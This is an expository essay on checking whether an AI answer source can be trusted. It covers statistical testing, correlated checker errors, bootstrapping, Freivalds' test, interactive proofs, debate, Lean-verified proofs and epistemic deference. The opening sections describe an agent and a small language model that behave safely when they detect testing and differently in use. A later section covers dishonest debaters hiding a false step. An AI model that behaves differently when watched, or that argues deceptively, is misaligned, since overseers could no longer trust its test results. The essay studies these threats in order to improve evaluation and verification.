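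The third assumption nearly states the conclusion, so the theorem is only as interesting as the evidence that real systems could satisfy that assumption. Santos-Grueiro offers two demonstrations. One is a simulation in which agents cross a grid containing deadly lava. In every test layout, visible guardrails line the bridge. A cautious agent avoids lava in all conditions. A second agent takes the safe path when it sees plenty of guardrails and a risky short cut otherwise. Over 100,000 test runs each, the cautious agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second agent 0.008%. In simulated use, where guardrails were present only half the time, the failure rates were 0.024% and 48.4%.

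The methods of the last section would have given both agents excellent reliability figures, and one of those figures would have been wrong by a factor of about 6,000. The second agent need not intend to deceive. An agent that had simply learned to find its way by the guardrails could also pass the test, then get lost in use without them.

In the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one response when its instructions said it was under evaluation and another when they said it was in use. On new questions it switched correctly every time. When he reworded the instructions, however, it gave the intended response in only 15.9% of cases, and in most cases it did not produce a valid response. This shows that a language model can learn to switch responses this way, and that training it to do so takes little effort. The result is weak evidence that ordinary training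 produces this behavior by accident, because here the training rewarded nothing else.

The paper also limits how far behaviour can differ between test and use. Let *I* be the amount of information that the available signals carry about whether a test is going on, measured in units in which the result of a coin toss carries about 0.7. Let *V* be the largest difference between test and use in the probability of any kind of response. Then

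*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

If the signals carry no information, the system cannot behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. But a claim of very high reliability requires *I* to be extremely small. To guarantee that no probability shifts by more than 1 in 10,000, *I* must be no larger than 0.000000005. A set of questions written specially for a test is very unlikely to be that well disguised. It would be safer to take a random sample of the answers that the system gives in ordinary use and mark them afterwards, because nothing could distinguish the sampled questions in advance. The difficulty is that ordinary questions rarely have known answers to mark against.

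Tests still find failures and support claims about the conditions they cover, and Santos-Grueiro does not conclude that they are useless or that a system which passes is probably deceptive. To go further, he proposes recording what happens inside the system as well as what it answers. Two systems may give the same answers through different computations, which a record of their internal states could distinguish. An examiner might find, for instance, that a model represents whether it is under test and that this affects its answer. He does not claim that present tools can do this dependably, and it is still an open problem whether a given internal feature indicates sound behaviour or a short cut that works only under test. Such evidence would also leave honest mistakes undetected, because a system can use the same faulty method under test and in use.

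### When the checker shares the system's blind spots

A common response to these difficulties is to bring in a second system to check the first. How much this helps depends on whether they fail on the same questions. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, analyses the problem for AI models that write software and other models that review it. For each task, let *b* be the chance that the first model makes a mistake and *t* the chance that the checker would miss it. Averaged over all tasks, and assuming that the two err independently on any given task, the chance that a mistake gets through is

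average of *b* × average of *t* + covariance of *b* and *t*.

The covariance measures how much *b* and *t* rise and fall together. Suppose that one question in ten is hard. The oracle is wrong on 11% of hard questions and 1% of easy ones, which averages 2%. The checker misses 41% of mistakes on hard questions and 1% on easy ones, which averages 5%. If we multiplied the averages, we would estimate that one answer in 1,000 is wrong and gets past the checker. The real figure is 4.6 in 1,000, because the oracle and the checker both do worse on hard questions.

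As the last section mentioned, separately written programs often fail together for this reason. Ghanem argues that AI models are likely to be worse, because they may share training data or descend from the same earlier model. An engineering standard may count a checker as independent because a different organisation runs it, but two organisations can license the same model. He cites work in which more capable language models made more similar errors, and other work in which models acting as judges favoured their own output. Nobody has yet directly measured shared failures across building, defending and testing software together, and Ghanem presents that part of his argument as a hypothesis. His proposed measure divides the checker's miss rate on the first model's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and the ratio in the example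 above is 4.6.

In the extreme case, the only check on a system is its own output. *Reliabilism Leveled* (Jonathan Vogel, 2000) describes a driver called Roxanne who trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. When she sees the needle point to "full", she believes that the tank is full, and so concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion. After many such occasions, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. She has never looked in the tank, and a gauge stuck on "full" would have produced the same perfect record.

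Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used it against reliabilism, a theory on which, roughly, a true belief is knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If Roxanne's gauge is accurate, the theory seems to let her use bootstrapping to learn that it is, which is absurd. Stewart Cohen (2002), in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge*, argued that the same problem arises for any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. By Bayes' theorem, Roxanne's record should not change her confidence in the gauge, because she was certain to get that record whether the gauge was good or bad.

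If a source gave knowledge only to those who already knew it was reliable, people could hardly begin to know anything. To check eyesight, a person has to use touch, memory or more eyesight, and each of these would need checking first. In *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston (1986) examined arguments of this kind, such as the argument that perception is reliable because it has usually been right. This argument is circular because a person can establish its premises only by relying on perception, even though none of the premises states the conclusion. Alston held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion, provided that perception really is reliable. That condition matters because a believer in crystal balls could construct a parallel argument, which would look just as good to the believer.

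Later philosophers disagreed about how much of this to accept. James Van Cleve argued that people must allow some reasoning of this kind or give up most of what they think they know. Michael Bergmann held that circular support can be harmless for someone who has no reason to question a source, but cannot help someone who already doubts it. Michael Titelbaum thought the fault lay in Roxanne's procedure, which could never have produced evidence against the gauge, whatever the needle showed.

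The case for tolerating circular tests is much weaker for an oracle than for eyesight. Nobody can test all of their senses at once without relying on them, but people can check an oracle by other means, as a driver can check a fuel gauge with a dipstick. Asking whether an oracle is always right already raises a doubt about it, so on Bergmann's view its own word cannot settle the matter. Few people would ask an oracle whether it is reliable and believe the answer. The same mistake is harder to notice if a second copy of the oracle marks its answers, or if examiners change the key wherever the oracle disagrees with it. Epoch avoided this mistake when it corrected FrontierMath, because people reviewed what the AI had flagged.

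### Choosing an infallible guide

Theologians argued over a similar problem long before computers. The Catholic Church claims to teach infallibly on faith and morals under certain conditions, and part of the appeal is that believers need not rely on their own uncertain judgement. William Chillingworth, a seventeenth-century Anglican, objected that believers must still use that judgement to decide which church, if any, is infallible. George Salmon, a Dublin theologian, made the same objection in *The Infallibility of the Church* (1888). Both argued that believers who choose a guide by fallible judgement can be no more certain of what it teaches than of that judgement.

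John Henry Newman, an Anglican priest who became a Catholic cardinal, had already answered this line of argument in his *Grammar of Assent* (1870). If only an infallible judgement could identify an infallible guide, one would need another infallible judgement to approve the first, and so on without end. He also distinguished certitude, which concerns one particular proposition, from infallibility, a gift that covers "all possible propositions in a given subject-matter". A person can be certain that two and two make four and still make mistakes in long sums. Similarly, Newman thought, a believer could be certain that the Church is infallible without being infallible about anything else. *Newman the Fallibilist* (2023) argues that he was not an infallibilist about knowledge, although his emphasis on certitude has led some readers to think he was.

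Newman's distinction answers the charge that only an infallible person could be certain of an infallible guide, but it does not show that anyone has good grounds for that certainty. A person can grasp at once that two and two make four. "This guide is infallible" is also a single proposition, but it covers every answer the guide will ever give on its subject. As the last section showed, no track record can establish that much. Catholics instead based their certainty on a divine promise to the Church. The nearest equivalent for a machine would be a proof that its method cannot produce a wrong answer.

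Ronald Knox, a later convert, compared the believer to a bather who wades out cautiously until the water is breast-high and then begins to swim. In the passages that *What is infallibility for* quotes, people use reason to recognise the Church as a guide, and then ask to be taught. People would like to use an oracle the same way, testing it on questions they can check and then trusting it on those they cannot. The bather is safe because deep water supports a swimmer just as shallow water does, but an oracle's answers to checkable questions give no such assurance about its other answers.

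Some arithmetic shows where Chillingworth and Salmon were right. Suppose you are 90% sure that an oracle is infallible, and think it would still be right 80% of the time if it were not. Your confidence in any one answer should then be 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 98%, which is higher than your confidence in the judgement that picked the oracle. The advantage grows as you ask more questions, because the oracle's chance of getting them all right never drops below 90%, while your own chance keeps falling. So a fallible judge can gain a great deal from an infallible guide. But you are still only 90% sure that it is infallible, and if you check its answers only against its own claims, your confidence will stay at 90% however long you follow it.

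## Checking an answer you could not have found

For some questions, nobody needs an oracle's record of past answers, because a person can check the answer itself with much less work than it took to find. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed colleagues at a meeting that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not a prime number. On the blackboard he multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2⁶⁷ − 1. Finding the two factors had reportedly taken him three years of Sundays, but anyone in the room could repeat the multiplication that afternoon.

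The two factors are a certificate, meaning extra material that lets someone check an answer with less work than finding it would take. A machine that got nine factorisations in ten wrong would still be useful, since its users could multiply out the factors and discard the wrong answers. Step 2 of the argument requires us to know that the system is always right, and a certificate makes that unnecessary for the answer it comes with. But a certificate gives the system no special standing, because people believe Cole's factors on the basis of the multiplication and would believe them just as firmly if a stranger had supplied them.

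### Freivalds' test

Much of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. If two matrices *A* and *B* each have 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, finding their product by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a claim that *AB* = *C* without working out the product again.

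The checker tosses a coin for each column and writes down the results as a list *r* of 0s and 1s. The checker then computes *Br* and *A*(*Br*), computes *Cr* separately, and compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. If *AB* equals *C*, they always agree. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only a million multiplications, so the whole round takes three million at most.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product *AB* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the machine gives the last number as 51.

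| Coin tosses *r* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Does the round expose the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | No |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | No |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Yes |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Yes |

Two of the four possible lists expose the error. To see why the test never does worse than this, let *D* = *AB* − *C*. If the claim is false, *D* has an entry *d* that is not zero, say in row *i* and column *j*. The round misses the error only if every entry of *Dr* is zero, including the *i*-th, which is

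*d* × *r*ⱼ + (terms that depend on the other tosses).

Once every coin except the *j*-th has been tossed, the terms in brackets add up to a fixed number, and the last toss adds either 0 or *d* to it. These two totals differ, so at most one of them is zero. The chance of missing the error is therefore at most 1/2.

Each new round with fresh tosses halves that chance. After 20 rounds it is at most 1 in 1,048,576, and the checker has done about 6% of the multiplications that the schoolbook method needs.

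The statistical tests described earlier would have needed millions of marked answers to reach a figure of one in a million, and the result would have depended on assumptions about the machine. Freivalds' test needs no such assumptions, because its only randomness comes from the checker's own coin flips. It works even against a machine designed to defeat it, as long as the machine has to fix *C* before the checker flips the coins. The guarantee covers only that product, so the checker has to run the test again for the next one.

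### Checkers that cannot repeat the work

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan generalised the idea in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989). Their checker receives an input *x* and a program that is supposed to solve some problem. It may run the program on *x* and on any other inputs it chooses, and then outputs "correct" or "buggy". It must satisfy two conditions:

1. If the program is right on every input, the checker almost always outputs "correct".
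2. If the program is wrong on *x*, the checker almost always outputs "buggy".

The user can make "almost always" as strict as they like by adding rounds. If the program is right on *x* but wrong on another input, either output is acceptable.

Blum and Kannan also required the checker to be faster than any program that solves the problem. This saves time, and it also prevents the checker from simply containing another program for the same task, which might make the same mistakes. To check that a program has sorted a million names correctly, for instance, a checker only has to confirm that each name follows the one before it in the alphabet and that no name has been added or lost. It can do this without sorting the names itself, which partly answers the worry about shared blind spots.

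For some yes-or-no questions, only one of the answers is known to be easy to check. If an oracle says that a school can have a timetable without clashes, it can prove this by producing one. If it says that no such timetable exists, there is no known kind of proof that is short in every case.

### Questioning a stronger machine

For some of these lopsided problems, a conversation can replace the missing certificate. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in the 1980s. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited time and random coin tosses questions a prover with unlimited computing power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

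Suppose a friend claims that two wines taste different, but you cannot tell them apart. You toss a coin out of your friend's sight to choose which wine to pour, then ask your friend which it is. If the wines taste the same to everyone, your friend can only guess, and the chance of getting 20 glasses in a row right is less than one in a million. So 20 correct answers can convince you that the wines taste different, even though you cannot taste the difference yourself.

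Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson used the same trick for networks of points joined by lines. Two networks are "isomorphic" if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two networks are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. To test a claim that they are not, the verifier secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the networks are not isomorphic, a powerful prover can always tell. If they are, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the prover can only guess. Scott Aaronson notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that there is not even a consensus that this problem is hard for ordinary computers, so the example illustrates the method but may not show that a verifier needs it.

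Aaronson also describes how someone with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, could use such a conversation to make experts statistically certain that the proof exists. The experts would learn nothing about it except an upper limit on its length.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that the yes-or-no problems that have an interactive proof are exactly those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists write this theorem as IP = PSPACE. These problems include working out who wins many board games when the board can be any size.

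The main step, which Shamir took from work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, checks a sum. Suppose a prover claims that the values of a polynomial *g* with 50 variables add up to *S* over every way of setting the variables to 0 or 1. The sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, far too many for the verifier to add up. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime *p*.

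1. The verifier asks for a polynomial in the first variable alone, obtained by summing over the other 49. It checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to *S*.
2. It picks a random number below *p*, substitutes it for the first variable, and repeats the procedure with the second variable.
3. After 50 rounds every variable has a random value, and the verifier works out *g* at that single point without help.

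If *S* is wrong, the prover must send a wrong polynomial in the first round to pass the check. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points, so the wrong polynomial almost certainly has the wrong value at the random number, and the prover must then defend a new false claim. This repeats each round until the verifier exposes the latest false claim with its own calculation. If no variable has a power above 2 and *p* is about 2⁶¹, the chance that a false claim survives is at most 100/2⁶¹, or less than 1 in 20 quadrillion.

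Shamir's theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, which no real oracle has. *Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles*, by Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum, reduced the prover's work to a practical level for calculations that many processors can share. Rounding is another obstacle. In Freivalds' test, it makes the two sides differ slightly even when the product is right, and a checker that tolerates small differences may accept a small error. Language models round constantly, and *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (2026) deals with calculations of this type.

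A verifier can check more with two provers than with one. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) compares the provers to suspects whom the police question separately, so that each one's story can be checked against the other's. The length of the conversation grows only with a power of the logarithm of the computation's length, so the verifier can check a calculation exponentially longer than any it could carry out. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, and they could even be two copies of the same model, but an institution using this method must make sure they don't communicate during the questioning.

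### Training a model to prove its answers

An ordinary language model has not learned to take part in such a conversation. Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum trained small models to do so in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2025. Their test problem was finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both.

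The greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 is 21. The certificate is a pair of multipliers, −3 and 7. The verifier checks that 21 divides both numbers and that −3 × 1,071 + 7 × 462 = 21. Any number that divides both 1,071 and 462 must also divide that sum, which is 21, so no larger common divisor exists.

A model trained only to give the answer was right more than 99% of the time, but it offered no proof. After training on examples of successful proofs, a model gave a right answer with a valid proof about 60% of the time. Further training that rewarded it for convincing the verifier raised this to about 78%. Training on examples that also spelled out the intermediate steps worked best, at about 96%.

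The remaining 4% are less worrying than a 4% error rate would be, because the verifier rejects them and the user knows to look elsewhere. The guarantee against accepting a wrong answer comes entirely from the verifier, so it holds for any model, however badly trained. The model's success rate is only an average over questions like those it was trained on. The method also requires a sound verifier, which was easy to write for a problem that Euclid solved, but writing one is the hard part for most questions people would bring to an oracle.

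### Letting two systems argue

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018) as a way to check answers without a verifier for each problem. Two systems defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. A long argument for a false answer must contain a false step. The opponent can challenge that step, then challenge the defence of it, until the dispute comes down to something the judge can check. Irving and colleagues showed that, if both sides play perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any question in PSPACE.

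Real systems don't play perfectly. A dishonest debater may break a false claim into many parts so that finding the faulty one would take an impossible amount of work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, describes a form of debate in which the honest side can win with about as much computing as its opponent. The theorem assumes stability, which means roughly that tiny changes in how probable each part is don't greatly change the conclusion. It is unknown whether arguments about real questions meet this condition.

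*Refereed Learning* (2025) proves a result about a narrower task, choosing the more accurate of two models. The user consults two competing systems, knowing that one is honest but not which. By using each system to check the other, the user can find a model nearly as accurate as the better one after looking up only one correct answer. With a single system to consult, the same precision could require looking up almost every answer. This would greatly ease the shortage of answer keys if anyone could guarantee that one of the two systems is honest.

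The experiments are encouraging but modest. Akbir Khan and colleagues, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without any help. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges saw which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some of the verifiable evidence that a debate needs. A judge without such evidence may side with the more persuasive system.

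### A perfect oracle for chess endings

Chess players already have a perfect oracle for endgames with few pieces. An endgame tablebase lists every such position and gives the result with best play on both sides. The largest complete tables cover all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, for a total of more than 400 trillion positions.

Programmers build a tablebase backwards:

1. List every legal position with the chosen pieces, and mark each checkmate as lost for the player whose turn it is.
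2. Mark a position as won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. Mark a position as lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new marks appear. All the remaining positions are draws.

A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so programmers finish the tables for fewer pieces first. They also record the round in which each mark appears to learn how many moves the win takes.

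We can check the table without trusting the program that built it. A second program can compare each position's mark with the marks of the positions one move away. If a position is marked "won in ten moves", at least one move must lead to a position where the opponent loses in nine, and no move may lead to a quicker loss. If every mark fits its neighbours, the checkmates are right, and the checking program has the rules of chess right, then the whole table is right. Joe Hurd went further in *Formal Verification of Chess Endgame Databases* (2005). He built tables for all endings with four pieces and no pawns, and proved by machine that they follow from the laws of chess.

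The tables have overturned expert opinion. For more than a century, players believed that a knight could hold out against two bishops in a certain defensive set-up. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, though it can take 66 moves. The grandmaster Walter Browne had earlier played a queen against a rook defended by Thompson's computer, from a position that perfect play would win in 31 moves. Browne failed to win within the 50 moves the rules allow. After studying the ending, he tried again and won on the fiftieth move.

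Experts can often see that a tablebase move works without being able to say why. In the 1990s Lewis Stiller found a position in which a rook and knight beat two knights but need 243 moves to force a decisive capture. The chess writer Tim Krabbé found the moves incomprehensible, and thought a grandmaster would play such an ending no better than a beginner. The tablebase stores only results, with no plan or principle that would help a player remember them. It is just as reliable without one, so a player who wants only the right move has no reason to doubt it.

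### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, the natural certificate is a proof, but experts can take months to read one. When OpenAI entered an earlier round of the First Proof challenge, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness at this level is hard to establish without expert review. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, offers a way round the shortage of experts. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step against basic axioms. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof.

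Quartz (2026) reported in August that OpenAI's Astra had solved ten problems, each open for at least ten years. OpenAI published Lean proofs of all ten, and none of them uses "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean.

The company's October release was much larger and less fully checked. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs by late November. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some results without Lean proofs might be flawed.

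Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about those without Lean proofs. According to Infobae, he also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. Certificates can show that particular results are true, but without a record of the failures, nobody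 can calculate how often the model succeeds.

### What a checked proof can still get wrong

Littlewood and Strigini, writing about safety-critical software, argued that a proof does not bring certainty because the proof may be faulty, or the formal statement it proves may not match the world.

The largest recent test of the first point came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the communities around Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof.

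The variety matters because Lean has had bugs, and two separately written kernels are unlikely to have the same one. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. A claim of perfection needs this kind of argument, though here it covers only a small program with a single task, not the model that found the proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland's own check confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no other unproved assumptions.

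Some doubt remains. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that James Maynard of Oxford put his confidence in the proof at 98% or 99%. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require a solution to have been in print for two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

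A certificate must also be complete. Alpöge published a second result on the day of the Riemann proof, with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. It concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Hindustan Times reports that a key step in their paper depends on a file of numerical data that they did not release with it. Until they release the file, nobody else can fully check the result.

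Littlewood and Strigini's second point applies inside mathematics too, because a proof in Lean establishes only the exact statement in the code. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved the version already in Mathlib, which experts had vetted. Matching a whole written proof to its Lean version is much harder. In September, OpenAI had published an earlier Navier–Stokes result, for a fluid acted on by an outside force, both as a paper and in Lean. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the two do not match.

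Bastounis and colleagues illustrate the danger with a school-level example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of this, which factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. Astra returned a correct proof, which Lean accepted. Lean had confirmed the theorem, but a reader who concluded that the written proof was correct would have been wrong.

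In the Navier–Stokes paper, one estimate requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The physicists who judged OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof also relied on the Lean version. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied, after checking that the Lean statement matches the problem. They published about a million lines of Lean, but the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand", remained private.

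Mathematicians are thus in much the same position as chess players with a tablebase. Alpöge admits that he is not yet expert in the parts of the argument that Claude worked out. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, found that 40% of OpenAI's Lean proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in Mathlib. Such detours do not affect correctness, but they make a proof harder to learn from. Many mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, and they wanted a proof in order to learn why.

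Outside mathematics, a wrong formal statement can be fatal. In September 1993 an Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway in a changing wind. The software allowed full braking measures only once it detected enough weight on both main wheels or enough wheel speed. One side touched down late and the wheels slid on the water, so the spoilers and reverse thrust were delayed by about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the runway and two people died. The software had followed its specification, so a correct proof that it did so would not have prevented the accident. The same problem occurs harmlessly in some of the chess tables, which ignore the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. A position that they correctly mark as won may therefore be a draw in a tournament.

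### Questions with no known certificate

Some practical questions have something close to a certificate. If an oracle says that a particular valve is making an engine stall, a mechanic can replace the valve and start the engine. A biopsy can confirm many diagnoses. But medicine has nothing comparable to Lean, as Hindustan Times points out. A doctor deciding which of two treatments will suit a patient better can usually try only one first.

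Long-range forecasts are harder to check. The question "Will these two countries be at war before 2060?" has a definite answer, but nobody can check it today. An oracle could give its reasons, and a historian could check the facts in them. A formal proof could show that the forecast follows from a model of how states behave. But neither would show that states actually behave that way, which is what the user needs to know. Waiting until 2060 would settle the question too late to be useful. And if the oracle had given a 70% chance of war, neither outcome would prove it wrong.

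It is unclear what a certificate for a value judgement would certify. Suppose a hospital asks the oracle whether to spend its remaining budget on one expensive operation for a child or on hip replacements for 40 pensioners. An accountant can check the costs, and doctors can check the expected benefits. A proof could show that the oracle's recommendation follows from a principle, such as gaining the most years of healthy life. But someone who thinks a child's life should come first has no reason to accept the recommendation, and no known test would settle which principle is right. An oracle that had learned the wrong principle and applied it without error would pass all these checks.

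## Whether a better source should replace your own judgement

When an answer comes without a certificate, the user has only the oracle's word and their own opinion. Step 3 of the argument is that if we know a source is always right, we should believe it. Few people would dispute this. But philosophers disagree about how far we should defer to a source that is much more reliable than we are, but perhaps not perfect, when we already have a view on the question.

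### The preemption thesis

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski defended preemption in her book *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argued that an authority's belief gives you a reason to believe the same thing, and that this reason replaces your other reasons on the matter. Suppose the weather service forecasts a dry day, but your knee aches as it usually does before rain. If you treat the service as an authority, you should expect a dry day and give the knee no weight.

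Zagzebski adapted the idea from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* (McMyler, 2014) sets out his account. Raz thought that authorities serve people by weighing the reasons that already apply to those people and issuing directives that should reflect and replace those reasons. An authority is normally legitimate if people comply with their reasons better by following its directives than by working from the reasons directly. Raz was mainly concerned with laws and orders, and whether his account could support a duty to obey an oracle is a separate question. Zagzebski applies the idea to belief. In her version, you should treat someone as an authority if you conscientiously judge that you are more likely to reach the truth by believing them than by working it out yourself.

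You do not have to forget the reasons that the authority replaces. Zagzebski (2017) explains in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* that these reasons can still support beliefs on matters outside the authority's scope. For example, the aching knee may still be a good reason to see a doctor.

### The track-record argument in numbers

The track-record argument, the main one for preemption, also comes from Raz. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, Keren explains Raz's example of a person deciding whether to sell some shares. All the person knows about their financial adviser is that she decides correctly more often than they do. If they sometimes follow their own opinion instead of hers, they will do better than they would alone but worse than she does. To match her record, they have to follow her every time.

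Suppose you and a source answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and yes and no are equally likely to be correct. You are right 70% of the time, the source is right 95% of the time, and your errors are independent of the source's. On average, the results are as follows:

| | Source right | Source wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You right | 66.5 | 3.5 |
| You wrong | 28.5 | 1.5 |

You disagree on 32 questions, and the source is right on 28.5 of them, or 89%. If you always follow the source, you get 95 right, compared with about 89 if you keep your own answer in a randomly chosen quarter of the disagreements.

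The same calculation works for other sources. In the next table you are still right 70% of the time.

| Source's reliability | Chance that it is right when you agree | Chance that it is right when you disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 99.9% | 0.9996 | 0.998 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 |

The source's answer is the better bet in every row, so your opinion never changes which answer you should accept. But unless the source is perfect, your opinion does change how sure you should be. The track-record argument therefore gives a good reason to follow the source, but it does not show that you should ignore your own reasons. For example, a surgeon who operates only when she is at least 90% sure would go ahead based on the 95% source alone. If her own reading of the scan, which is right 70% of the time, pointed the other way, her confidence should fall below 90% and she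 should order another test.

The argument also assumes that you cannot tell when your own opinion is unusually good. Suppose you can recognise some questions on which you are right 99% of the time, while the source is still right on only 95% of them. When you disagree on one of these, the source is right just 16% of the time, so you should keep your own answer. If the source were right 99.9% of the time, you should defer to it even on these questions, because it would be right in 91% of such disagreements.

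Keren accepts preemption but thinks the track-record argument fails to establish it. A shareholder has only two options, since not deciding has the same effect as keeping the shares. With beliefs, you can also suspend judgement. If you did so whenever you and the 95% source disagreed, you would hold only 1.5 false beliefs per 100 questions, compared with five if you always followed it.

Avoiding 3.5 errors is a real advantage, but it means giving up 28.5 correct answers, which is worthwhile only if a false belief is more than eight times as bad as a true one is good. For the 99.9% source, a false belief would have to be more than 400 times as bad. Keren's objection is therefore strongest for sources that are only moderately better than their users, and it does not help anyone who has to act at once.

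Keren's other objection applies to very hard questions, where an oracle might be right more often than anyone else and still usually be wrong. He imagines ignorant Al, who is very likely to be mistaken on some subject, and sophomore Sue, who is slightly less likely to be mistaken. Al improves his chances of being right by adopting Sue's opinion, but this does not justify him in believing it. Before you believe a source, you need reason to think both that it is more reliable than you and that it is probably right.

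### When the source may be perfect

So far, the source's reliability has been a known number. But after a long clean record, people only think that the oracle is probably perfect, and they could be wrong.

Suppose you are 90% sure that the oracle is always right, and think that otherwise it is right only 60% of the time. The chance that its next answer is right is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.96. You work out the question yourself, with your usual 70% reliability, and reach a different answer.

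A perfect source disagrees with you only when you are wrong, which is 30% of the time. The flawed source disagrees with you when exactly one of you is wrong, and the chance of that is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 46%. The disagreement is therefore evidence that you have the flawed one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the source is perfect falls to

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.46) ≈ 0.85,

and the chance that this particular answer is right falls from 0.96 to 0.91. You should still accept the answer, but you should be less sure of it and of the source.

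Five disagreements in a row would bring the chance of perfection down to about one in two. Agreements would raise it again, so the long-run test is whether you disagree on about 30 questions in 100, as you would with a perfect source, or about 46. A person who is often wrong can therefore collect evidence about a much better source without an answer key, provided they know roughly how reliable they are and their mistakes are independent of the source's. Unlike Roxanne with her petrol gauge, they can find evidence against their source.

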